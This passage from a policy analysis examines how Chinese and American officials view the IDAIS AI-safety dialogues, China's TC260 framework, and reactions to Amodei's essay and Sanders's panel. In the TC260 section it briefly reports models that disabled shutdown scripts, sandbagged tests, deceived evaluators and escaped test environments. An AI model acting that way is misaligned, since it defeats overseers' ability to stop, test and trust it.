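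The lists of signatories leave out any Chinese scientists who stayed away because they distrusted SAIF, and their views matter most. Five people who kept coming back are among the least likely to think badly of the organizers.

### Fair organizers or a useful forum

Chinese scientists may return to these dialogues because they consider the conveners fair, because they find the forum useful whatever they think of its organizers, or both. Most of the evidence fits either explanation. In a hypothetical case, scientists who think the organizers fair accept nine invitations out of ten, those who have no opinion of them but like the forum accept eight, and those who think them seriously unfair to China accept three. Accepting an invitation would then be some evidence that a scientist doesn't think the organizers seriously unfair, but it would barely help distinguish the first group from the second.

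Yao has returned four times. Suppose the chance of returning each time is 0.9 for a scientist who thinks the organizers fair, 0.8 for one who merely likes the forum, and 0.3 for one who thinks the organizers seriously unfair. If each decision were independent, four returns would be about 1.6 times as likely from the first scientist as from the second, and 81 times as likely as from the third. Real decisions are less independent than that, especially for a co-founder, who would find it awkward to leave. Still, for Yao and the others, attendance is decent evidence against a strong sense of unfairness but poor evidence of trust.

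Some of the Chinese scientists' conduct is easier to explain if they value only the forum. Xue discusses international cooperation without mentioning IDAIS, and Yao promotes Shanghai. Seminars with SAIF and the decision to co-host a meeting with it fit better with real acceptance of the organizer, at least in Yao's case. But Yao is himself one of the conveners, so his judgement is weak evidence of their fairness. The views of Fu, Xue and Zeng would be more informative, but there is less evidence of how they deal with SAIF itself.

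Fu's record is the most useful evidence on national bias. She has publicly accused the American government of obstructing China, so she could probably have criticized an American non-profit with little political risk at home, or quietly stopped attending, but she signed another statement. She may have kept any doubts to herself out of courtesy, or to avoid discrediting statements she had signed. Still, she probably does not see SAIF as a tool of the American government.

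The same record contains almost nothing about agenda bias. All five scientists already believed that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, or came to believe it, so they had little reason to complain that the organizers focused on that danger. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists Tang Jie and FAR.AI's Adam Gleave among the first signatories of another appeal, so Tang also supports limits on AI outside IDAIS. The scientists have mostly raised their differences with the organizers elsewhere. Fu defended open-source AI in Paris, and Xue told Sanders that the United States and China should help poorer countries gain access to the technology. Neither publicly blamed IDAIS for giving such subjects less attention.

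Confidential interviews would reveal more, provided the interviewer had no ties to SAIF or its donors and also spoke to people who had declined to attend or sign. Asking whether the organizers were fair would probably produce polite answers. More useful questions would be who wrote the first draft of a statement, whether anyone tried and failed to add a subject, and what happened when a Chinese guest objected to a sentence.

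## How Chinese officials and policy institutes read Western warnings about AI

The Chinese scientists who keep returning to IDAIS already share its concern about advanced AI. Officials in Beijing have made no such commitment, so their speeches, standards and press briefings show more directly how the state receives Western warnings. In 2026 they endorsed much of what Western researchers say about the danger, often in similar words, but accused some of the Americans giving these warnings of wanting to hold China back. Officials could therefore welcome the subject that a convener such as SAIF raises but still suspect its motives.

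### Official warnings about loss of control

Xi Jinping made safety one of the four main themes of his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He urged countries to prevent abuse of the technology and "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Xiao Qian is deputy director of CISS, the Tsinghua centre that Fu Ying has directed.

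One of the five principles in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) follows Xi's passage almost phrase by phrase, from laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keeping AI "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, drafted the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and released it on 14 September, as reported in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The match with Xi's wording suggests that the principle reflects more than the personal views of a few technical experts.

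TC260 describes several dangers that Western safety researchers have stressed for years. In the preface, it says AI is already showing signs of "recursive self-improvement" (自我递归提升), in which AI systems help make better AI systems, and warns that development could outrun human control. The risks it lists for AI models include taking permissions and resources without authorization, deceiving evaluators (欺骗评测人员), hiding their real abilities and refusing orders.

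The committee also gives examples from industry reports. Some models rewrote or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after a user told them to stop. Others did badly on purpose when they noticed they were being tested. Still others broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last example sounds like the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though TC260 does not name a company.

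These concerns predate the American debate of 2026. Realtid's *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig*, a Swedish article that relies on Reuters, traces them through the two earlier versions of the framework. In 2024 the drafters would not rule out that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power. In 2025 they added that such behaviour could follow a sudden leap in intelligence and introduced the principle on preventing loss of control. The framework may therefore have influenced Xi's speech, as well as being influenced by it.

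However, Framework 3.0 is guidance that companies do not have to follow. Poe Zhao, founder of the publication Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that TC260 asks developers to check safety during training but gives no independent evaluator an enforceable right to watch them do it. Listing a danger takes a committee little effort, but restricting a valuable industry because of it would be a much larger sacrifice for the government, so the framework is weak evidence that Beijing would impose such restrictions.

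Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, asked people involved in the 2025 version of the framework about its passages on misuse and loss of control. In May 2026, he recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that they said the subject was on the agenda, but they did not yet know what they thought about it.

English-speaking readers often encounter Chinese officials' remarks in collections that Western authors compiled for a purpose, and these collections give a stronger impression of alarm. MIRI's memo quotes China's UN ambassador, who told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments, and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned at Davos in 2025 of a "gray rhino" (an obvious danger that everyone ignores). Ding was talking about reckless competition between countries, so his remark could be a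 warning about AI, a complaint about American policy, or both.

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* says that it drew on Chinese-language searches for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment" and concentrated on statements that acknowledged extreme risks. It also says that it does not try to describe the debate over how likely those risks are. An outsider would have to read the documents that put other concerns first to learn how much weight officials give extreme risks.

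### Political and social risks

Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, thinks Western safety experts too often assume that China shares their concerns. He says the leading American companies are racing to get AI systems to develop better ones, and many of their leaders think this process could soon accelerate beyond human control. Chinese companies are working on the same thing, but they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, so they consider that moment a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree and concentrate on secure supply chains and wider use of AI in the economy.

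According to Chan, officials worry more about fake videos of political leaders, chatbots that give politically unacceptable answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, psychological dependence, harm to children, and unrest that could threaten the Communist Party. Most of China's AI regulation addresses these problems. Companies must register most new public models and put them through tests before release, label AI-generated content, and limit how human their chatbots seem. Chan questions why Beijing, if it does not expect an imminent crisis, would agree to slow down while its companies are trying to catch up.

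The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has published a list of six AI risks that fits Chan's argument well. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarizes the list, which puts political security first and also includes cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign technological monopoly, disruption of social governance, and changes in warfare. The list does not include AI systems escaping human control. A security minister would probably put political security first whatever his colleagues thought, so the list is better evidence of his ministry's views than of the whole government's.

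Framework 3.0 has a similar balance. Of the 17 risks that TC260 lists as inherent in AI technology, seven concern data, such as contaminated or badly labelled training material, and only one concerns models that deceive or disobey people. These counts are a crude measure of emphasis, since the committee gave that one risk a special box of examples. But the committee also calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). State media coverage was equally practical. The officials and experts quoted in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) talked about contaminated data, back doors in open-source components, testing and the duties of companies, and none mentioned self-improvement or deception.

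Chinese and Western participants can also use the same term for different dangers. Soon after the American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI, in May 2024, a Chinese participant in several expert discussions wrote about them in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology policy. According to this account, American experts mainly wanted to know whether China took "existential risks" seriously, while most Chinese experts cared more about China's right to develop AI and how far American export controls would go. The writer defined existential risks as the use of AI to make or control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. To many Western safety researchers, the term also covers AI systems that act against human intentions even when nobody is misusing them. Two people at an IDAIS meeting could therefore endorse the same sentence about existential risk but understand it differently.

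Chan sees limited signs that official priorities are changing. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and Chinese security officials quickly recognized the damage it could do to their own infrastructure. Chinese state media covered the attack on Hugging Face widely. A senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China has since warned of "extreme loss of control", citing breakouts by American models.

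Chan's account of Beijing's priorities is consistent with Framework 3.0. His claim about timing looks weaker, because TC260 describes the self-accelerating trend as having already appeared (已显现). But the committee gives no dates, and an official can take a trend seriously while expecting its worst effects in the distant future.

Officials are therefore unlikely to find it strange when a convener raises loss of control, though many would rank other subjects above it. The IDAIS meeting in London, on cyberattacks and biological misuse, came closer to their concerns but only partly matched them. The London signatories addressed only non-state actors, whereas Chen cited American models as marking a new stage in cyberattacks.

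Sheehan has suggested that Beijing worries less than Washington does about foreign terrorists using AI and more about the United States itself. He called this idea half-baked, and both people he was talking to disagreed. The chair's statement from the Shanghai conference in July also counts against it. Xiao reports that the chair called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks.

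### The Foreign Ministry's replies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Two days later, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about these calls and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security. TC260 released its own warning about self-improving AI the same day.

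The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that spreading "threat narratives of all kinds" (各种威胁叙事), confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. The Chinese phrase could refer to the threat that AI poses to humanity or the threat that China supposedly poses to the United States, since the question had covered both. The headline of Xinhua's Chinese report added "AI" before "threat narratives", which suggests the first meaning.

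Translation also changed the tone of the reply. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* uses "threat narratives", which is close to the original. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) uses "fear-mongering", which implies that the danger is exaggerated. An American who read only the Xinhua version might conclude that Beijing considers warnings about AI overblown.

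Guo's remarks the next day make this unlikely. According to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), he noted what "some in the US AI industry" had been saying and called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". He also cited Framework 3.0 as part of China's own work on the problem. He probably objected more to Amodei's description of China than to Amodei's fears about AI. Zhao similarly reads the first reply as responding to how Amodei framed the issue, without taking a position on any particular method of slowing development.

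Guo also said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should have the main role in governing AI. Another spokeswoman, Mao Ning, had said in June that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). In the Geopolitechs account, Chinese experts explain the preference for the UN by saying that developing countries have a voice there. Writing the rules at the UN also serves Beijing's interests, because Washington and its allies would find it harder to dominate the process.

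A private dialogue does not compete with the UN as long as it only produces advice. It could conflict with China's preference for the UN if its organizers presented a small group's text as the basis for global rules. Not all Chinese experts insist on the UN. The Geopolitechs writer, a former international lawyer disappointed by the UN's slow work on cybersecurity, wanted China to stay open to other channels. TC260 promotes one such channel, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has launched in Shanghai. Xiao mentions that some people in Washington see that body as a rival to an American-led grouping, so there is suspicion of the other side's institutions in both capitals.

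### Amodei's essay and the charge of containment

Amodei wanted developers to slow down until safeguards improved, and he acknowledged that doing this worldwide would require cooperation with China. He also wanted the United States to stay ahead, which Chinese readers found hard to reconcile with his call for a slowdown. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that he urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), he predicted that his measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years.

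If both countries slowed down by the same amount, the gap between them would stay roughly the same, but chip controls would widen it. An official in Beijing who read the two proposals together could reasonably conclude that China was expected to accept both the general restraint and another that applied only to China. Amodei's defenders could reply that American companies can be careful only if nobody is close behind them. That is a coherent argument about safety, but China would get nothing in return for falling further behind.

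Chinese state media attributed the proposal to self-interest. Global Times, a nationalist newspaper under the Communist Party's People's Daily, counted 12 mentions of China in the essay. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei was contradicting himself and acting for commercial reasons. An editorial in the newspaper dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook" for the AI sector. Global Times is often harsher in tone than the Foreign Ministry, and Guo did not accuse Amodei of lying about the danger or trying to make money from it.

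This distrust had built up over at least a year. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would bar Chinese-controlled companies from its services, and the Foreign Ministry objected to the politicization of technology, as 李 reported in *商业炒作!美国一AI模型扬言禁止中企使用*. In May 2026 the company published a paper with two scenarios for 2028. In one of them, the United States kept a 12-to-24-month lead over China. Reporters for the official Science and Technology Daily complained in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) that Anthropic had advised Washington to get tougher when it could have encouraged dialogue.

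In August, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, named conditions for official talks. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the main condition was for the United States to first prove that its own companies are under the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. The account's writers also wanted a clear distinction between genuine security threats and other matters. Posts like this often indicate official thinking but do not bind the government. The two countries held their first round of talks within a month.

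Some official documents go further and treat American restrictions themselves as a risk to AI safety. In Framework 3.0, TC260 lists under supply-chain security the danger that "individual countries" will use technological monopoly and export controls to cut others off from chips, software and services. The same chapter covers models that deceive their testers. Chen, in his fourth risk, similarly accuses certain countries of restricting technology "in the name of" national security. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary, points out that an appendix to the framework also includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

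This broader meaning of safety creates a problem for organizers. Guest and colleagues wanted dialogues to avoid subjects that set the two countries against each other, and chip controls are clearly one of them. Organizers would therefore have a good practical reason to leave chip controls out. But a Chinese official could reasonably answer that his government lists export controls among AI safety risks, so a meeting on AI safety that omits them has already adopted the American definition of safety.

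Chinese officials and scholars also criticize the secrecy and power of American AI companies. TC260 complains that the makers of closed models design safety rules alone, that the rules are opaque, and that outsiders can hardly audit them. It also sees risks in open models, which Chinese companies often release, because users can remove their safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy. Li Yan works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) warned that the concentration of power in a few technology giants could intensify geopolitical competition. Li also called Mythos a "startling breakthrough", which suggests that Li does not think Anthropic invented the danger to sell its products.

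Chinese experts can be sympathetic to a warning from Anthropic when it does not call for restraining China. Early in 2026 the company fell out with the American government because it would not let the armed forces use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, agreed with Anthropic in an interview with China Daily that today's language models were too unreliable for such purposes, and he blamed the American military for encouraging an arms race. Yang (2026) reproduced the interview in *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理*. One interview in a state newspaper proves little about Chinese opinion, but it suggests that readers in China judge a warning partly by who would have to make concessions.

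### From companies to non-profits

All this criticism was of American companies and the American government. Guo's two replies, as reported, did not mention FAR.AI, SAIF or IDAIS, and neither did Chen's article in HK01's summary. It is unclear whether any other official text names them. Distrust of Anthropic cannot be taken as an official opinion of SAIF, which sells no AI models and has published no essay about keeping America ahead. Nor can an individual's distrust of AI companies be taken as an opinion of dialogue organizers. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote in a personal blog post that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply to everyone. He was writing about who should control a product, and dialogue organizers have no product.

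Xiao mentions IDAIS favourably. She lists it among the expert communities already discussing technical questions such as misuse by non-state groups, and says the main obstacles to progress are political. She also wants more safe venues, online or in third countries, where researchers can disagree without harming their careers or their chances of travelling. Her article is one scholar's opinion, and her institute is linked to IDAIS through Fu, but the article shows that a well-connected Chinese policy expert can recommend the series in public without apparent embarrassment.

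Suspicion could still spread from Anthropic to the conveners, most obviously through shared funders. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part. All three also back donors to FAR.AI, and Moskovitz backs SAIF's largest known donor. An official who believed that Amodei used safety as a cover for commercial interests could easily trace these funders to the dialogues. These connections would not show that SAIF takes Anthropic's side on chips, because rich people who worry about AI have funded many organizations, some of which disagree with one another.

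Similar proposals could also arouse suspicion. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have access to models during development, much as the IDAIS signatories have asked for outside tests. Several of the best open models are Chinese, so the London proposal to delay the release of some powerful open models could burden Chinese companies heavily even if it applied to everyone. The Beijing signatories wanted to tie market access to safety standards. An official who had read TC260's passage on export controls might ask who would write those standards and which country's products would fail them.

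The signatories can answer these questions better than Amodei can, because Chinese scientists signed the proposals and the Venice group wanted to keep safety separate from competition over AI capabilities. Amodei's essay linked the two. A convener that endorsed chip controls or an American lead, even at an unrelated event, would lose much of what distinguishes it from Amodei. FAR.AI's Washington conference, where speakers discussed export controls, came closer to such an endorsement than anything SAIF is known to have done.

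The Brookings Institution's experience suggests that Chinese institutes are not put off a convener merely because it is American. Brookings, a general policy think tank in Washington, and CISS have held 14 Track II dialogues on AI and international security since October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). The series continued after the United States introduced sweeping chip controls in 2022. Each side has also published three studies of AI terms, which should help with misunderstandings like the one over "existential risk". The essays in the CISS report cover safety, routes to more general AI, military uses and disinformation, a broader range than IDAIS has attempted.

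Brookings was not founded to address extreme AI risk, so its record cannot show how Chinese officials regard an organization that was. CISS has also worked with Western AI-risk groups, so it does not appear to have chosen one kind of partner over the other. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at CISS, told Lim and Kok that the proposed alert system for AI incidents would not require the two governments to trust each other first, because it rests on both acknowledging that they are vulnerable. A Chinese institute could work with SAIF on the same basis, accepting SAIF's account of the danger while still doubting the people who pay for the meetings.

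## How American officials and former diplomats read the conveners

In Washington, critics often accuse people who discuss AI risk with Chinese experts of being soft on China. Other critics think these people exaggerate the danger or know too little about negotiating with Beijing. Chinese officials, by contrast, suspect that some American warnings about AI are meant to hold China back.

No news report appears to quote a serving American official on IDAIS or SAIF by name. Congressional records and agency websites may contain such a remark, or one about FAR.AI. NIST lists FAR.AI as a consortium member but does not comment there on the dialogues. It is unclear whether any American scientist has published an account of how the IDAIS organizers treated participants. The fullest record of American reactions concerns a different kind of event, a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held in April 2026.

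### The panel of 29 April 2026

Sanders, an independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, chaired the panel at the Capitol on the evening of Wednesday 29 April. Max Tegmark and David Krueger sat beside him, and Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined online from China. The discussion lasted about 75 minutes and anyone could watch it live, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Most of the people in the room were congressional staff and progressive activists.

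All four guests agreed that Geoffrey Hinton was not exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. Tegmark thought the risk of civilization collapsing was probably much higher if AI stayed unregulated. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reports that Krueger compared creating superintelligence to "summoning an alien species" and estimated that companies could do it within five years. Xue said it was inaccurate to describe the United States and China as in an AI race. He wanted them to look for "safe zones" where their interests coincide, such as safety standards and technical protocols.

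President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing two weeks later. Sanders was also sponsoring a bill, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, to halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passed broader rules. Some Democrats disliked the bill too. Senator Mark Warner had called the moratorium "idiocy" because he thought it would give China an edge. Many critics attacked the bill and the panel together, so it is hard to tell how much of their anger was about the Chinese guests.

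### Softness on China

Two days before the event, Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, wrote that Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table" in decisions about American AI. He pointed out that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News (2026) that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but found them overstated. He objected to discussing them in partnership with the Chinese Communist Party.

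Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticized Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI." He added that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

Rick Crawford, the Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders "a threat to national security" and said he "embraces Chinese communism". In the clip that the left-wing blog Crooks and Liars (2026) transcribed, Crawford talked about Sanders's visit to the Soviet Union during the Cold War and did not mention AI. Particle News, a news aggregator, traces the remark to a Fox Business interview and connects it to the panel. Crawford was probably reacting to the panel, but his complaint was about Sanders's politics. In an interview summarized by Fox, Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, called the decision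 to host Chinese scientists "crazy", given China's record of espionage and intellectual property theft.

The Washington Post published an editorial the next day under the headline "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". 秦 wrote in a hostile Hong Kong commentary that the Post's writers thought Sanders was as naive as he had been in the Cold War and was helping Beijing by obstructing American AI. Republican politicians were therefore not the only ones making the charge.

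Butler made the most developed argument against cooperation in *Bernie the Dupe*, a column for a Wall Street Journal opinion newsletter. Sanders had cited Cold War arms control as a precedent. Butler replied that the Soviet Union often broke its agreements and complied only when credible American force compelled it. He compared Sanders to Henry Wallace, the former vice-president who ran for president in 1948 on friendlier relations with Moscow, and alleged that communists had run Wallace's campaign. Pugwash attracted similar suspicions in the United States.

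Butler's point about enforcement is a good objection to the treaty banning superintelligence that Sanders requested on 11 May. It is weaker against a discussion among scientists, because nobody at the panel promised anything that China could later break. The scientists could compare evidence about AI systems without trusting each other's governments.

Before the event, Sanders responded to criticism from Bessent and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He told reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could sit down together too. He accepted that the countries were competing but said they could still cooperate on safety, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). On 4 May, he wrote that even a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity would justify doing everything possible to prevent it.

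Sanders's comparison with Trump does not fully answer Bessent. A president negotiates for the United States and can decide what to concede, whereas Bessent objected to foreigners advising Congress on American rules. But Sanders's argument looked stronger in September, when Bessent announced an official AI dialogue with China. Bessent's two positions are compatible if he objects less to talking with China about AI than to letting Chinese experts influence American regulation.

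Taken literally, Bessent's objection would also apply to IDAIS, because Chinese scientists have signed statements asking governments, including Washington, to register powerful models and monitor large data centres. SAIF could answer that the American signatories were giving Beijing the same advice. That would show even-handedness, but it would not satisfy someone who wants the United States alone to set the standard.

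Critics also objected to the Chinese guests' official positions. Fox News described Xue and Zeng as linked to the Ministry of Science and Technology. The description is accurate, as Xue chairs an expert committee that the ministry backs and Zeng is also tied to it. But organizers of unofficial dialogues want guests with such connections because they are better able to tell officials in Beijing what the Americans said, even though scientists without government contacts would worry Congress less.

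### Alarmism about AI

In *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington* (2026), a column for the conservative website Townhall, Joe Grogan, who advised Trump on domestic policy in 2019 and 2020, both attributed "doomerist arguments" to Sanders and suggested that readers might wonder whose side the senator was on. Grogan also cited a claim by the American Energy Institute that 12 organizations opposed to data centres had received more than $39 million from foreign donors. SAIF's known donors are American, but Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian, helps fund one of FAR.AI's main supporters. A critic could therefore point to an indirect link between the dialogues and foreign money, though Estonia is an American ally.

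*Bernie's Beijing Panel and the Horseshoe AI Doomers*, published in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, comes closest to attacking AI-risk organizations as a group. It singles out Tegmark and effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has directed a lot of charitable money to AI risk. The article accuses the movement's donors of creating fake grassroots groups to spread the idea of "existential risk" among conservatives, and claims that only Beijing would benefit from an American slowdown.

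Critics could easily make the same accusation against SAIF, because its largest known donor, Open Philanthropy, has long been one of the main funders of effective altruism. Still, one newsletter is weak evidence of what officials think.

Grogan's claim that Sanders was helping China depends partly on Grogan's doubts about the danger. If advanced AI is unlikely to escape human control, then by slowing down the United States would give up some of its lead for little gain in safety. Better evidence of the danger might change the mind of someone who reasons this way. It would do less to persuade Butler, who admitted that some possible futures with AI might be scary but thought letting China shape them would be scarier. Conveners can answer a charge of alarmism by citing experiments, but answering a charge of softness on China requires explaining why Chinese participants are worth talking to.

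The accusation of alarmism still had support at the top of the government in September 2026. As Tegmark's Future of Life Institute hosted politicians and experts at a Washington conference on AI regulation, Trump called warnings about AI part of a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", according to The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026). He also telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who was on stage at a business conference, and told the audience over speakerphone that fears about AI must not interfere with the contest with China.

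Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, suspected that the companies calling for regulation wanted to shut out competitors. He cited AT&T, which sought regulation in 1913 and then held a monopoly for about 70 years. That motive is much more plausible for a company with products to protect than for a charity such as SAIF.

Members of Congress were growing more worried about AI's risks. The Future of Life Institute's conference drew politicians from both parties. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted to ban systems too powerful for humans to control, and Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, feared a surge in unemployment. Senator Ted Cruz, who had argued that the United States should beat China by out-innovating it, said of the risks, "This is scary stuff", according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday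 Threat*. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called for urgent talks with China on safeguards and testing. Bessent announced the official dialogue less than a week after Trump's "hoax" remarks, so the president's language did not reliably indicate whether his administration would discuss AI safety with Beijing.

One American advocacy group has tried to avoid both accusations. In Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the government must talk to China "from a position of strength" and called the Chinese Communist Party "our adversary". His group is trying to persuade conservatives that safety and competition both matter. Such language is the easiest defence against a charge of softness on China for an advocate who speaks only to Americans. SAIF cannot use it, because a convener who said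 the same would give Chinese participants good reason to suspect national bias.

### A public panel and a private dialogue

The reaction to Sanders's panel was probably more hostile than the reaction to a private dialogue would be. Sanders called the meeting, held it in the Capitol and used it to influence American politics. Track II dialogues are usually private, SAIF has no bill before Congress, and IDAIS has never met in the United States. Critics could also attack Sanders for his socialism and his visit to the Soviet Union, which they could not do with most scientists.

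A private dialogue may in one respect be more open to suspicion than a public panel. Anyone could watch the panel and check what Xue and Zeng said, but a congressman worried about espionage would have only a joint statement and the organizers' account of an IDAIS meeting. Both men have signed IDAIS statements, so anyone who objected to their presence at the Capitol would have the same grounds to object to the dialogues.

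If no official has criticized IDAIS, that does not necessarily mean the US government approves of it. Officials may not have heard of the series, or may see no political advantage in attacking a group of scientists. Some may find the meetings useful but prefer not to say so.

### Inexperience in diplomacy

In a September 2026 ChinaTalk article, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, supports talks on AI safety but thinks many people in the field expect too much from them. He calls scenarios such as Plan A, in which countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029, "wide-eyed". Beijing might see such a deal as a covert way to contain China. Its leaders have been building up their nuclear arsenal, Kimmel notes, and seem unwilling to negotiate limits while they are behind.

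His examples of failed diplomacy explain the caution. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended climate talks and several military and law enforcement dialogues. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States, the American defence secretary tried to use a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. In 2015, the two governments agreed not to support cyber theft intended to give their companies a commercial advantage, but neither trusted the other to judge that intent, and the agreement was short-lived.

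Kimmel also polled seven former American officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump or Biden, and six other experts who worked on Track II dialogues or AI safety. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated twelve possible topics for an official AI safety dialogue on feasibility (the chance that government talks would make meaningful progress) and value (the topic's importance for reducing serious risks).

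Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials were more doubtful that it would work. They rated only two topics above 50% feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which the Biden administration had already reached an agreement with China. The other was using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

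Kimmel's article does not explain how he converted ratings from 1 to 5 into percentages, which matters for topics rated near the middle. If the seven former officials' ratings of a topic added up to 20, the average would be about 2.9. That average converts to 46% if a rating of 1 counts as 0% and a rating of 5 as 100%, but to 57% if he divided the average by five. Under the first method, one official raising a rating from 2 to 4 would move the topic above 50%.

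The difference between the groups is harder to dismiss, but having twelve topics may make it look more certain than it is. If the groups were equally hopeful and each topic were a separate coin toss, the Track II group would lead on at least eleven of the twelve in only about one poll in 315. But the same thirteen people rated every topic, so the twelve results are not independent, and one very hopeful person could raise a group's average on all of them.

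Kimmel found the former officials through his own professional contacts and the Track II group through contacts and referrals, so the thirteen are not a random sample either. People who know each other often have similar opinions, and a diplomat with different contacts might have found seven officials who were more optimistic. Kimmel did the research at GovAI, which has links to most of the organizations behind IDAIS. He is therefore unlikely to have invented a criticism of the field, but his contacts in AI safety may come from a small part of it.

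The poll can still show that some experienced negotiators see value in the subject but doubt that governments will make progress on it. It cannot show how many people in Washington hold both views, or who is right about feasibility. The former officials may know of obstacles that the others overlook, or years of bad meetings may have made them too pessimistic about a new subject.

It also measured opinions of topics, not trust in SAIF or any other convener. The feasibility ratings were for government talks, so a low rating does not mean an unofficial meeting on the same topic would fail. A low rating could even be a reason to hold one, because scientists can explore a subject without having to reach an agreement that their governments would enforce.

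The results are fairly encouraging for SAIF's choice of subjects. Some of the twelve topics came from the analysis of policy documents by SAIF's Saad Siddiqui and colleagues. The topics with the best combined scores for value and feasibility included biological and chemical threats, controls on what AI models reveal about biology, and risks from non-state actors. The London signatories had chosen much the same topics five months earlier. But none of these topics scored above 50% for feasibility among the former officials.

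The charge of inexperience would be fairer if SAIF expected governments to adopt its more ambitious proposals quickly. Kimmel thinks treaties are unlikely in the near term, and he would probably say the same of the legal compact proposed in London. According to their published biographies, SAIF's two founders have worked in research, consulting and engineering, so a former negotiator might reasonably ask who advises them on what governments will accept. But some IDAIS participants, such as Fu Ying, have spent much of their lives in diplomacy.

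### The case for talking

Former officials have defended dialogue with China mainly as serving American interests. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society event in July 2026 that talks let Washington see where China is going with AI and what has succeeded or failed there. She called the talks a form of "self-preservation" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

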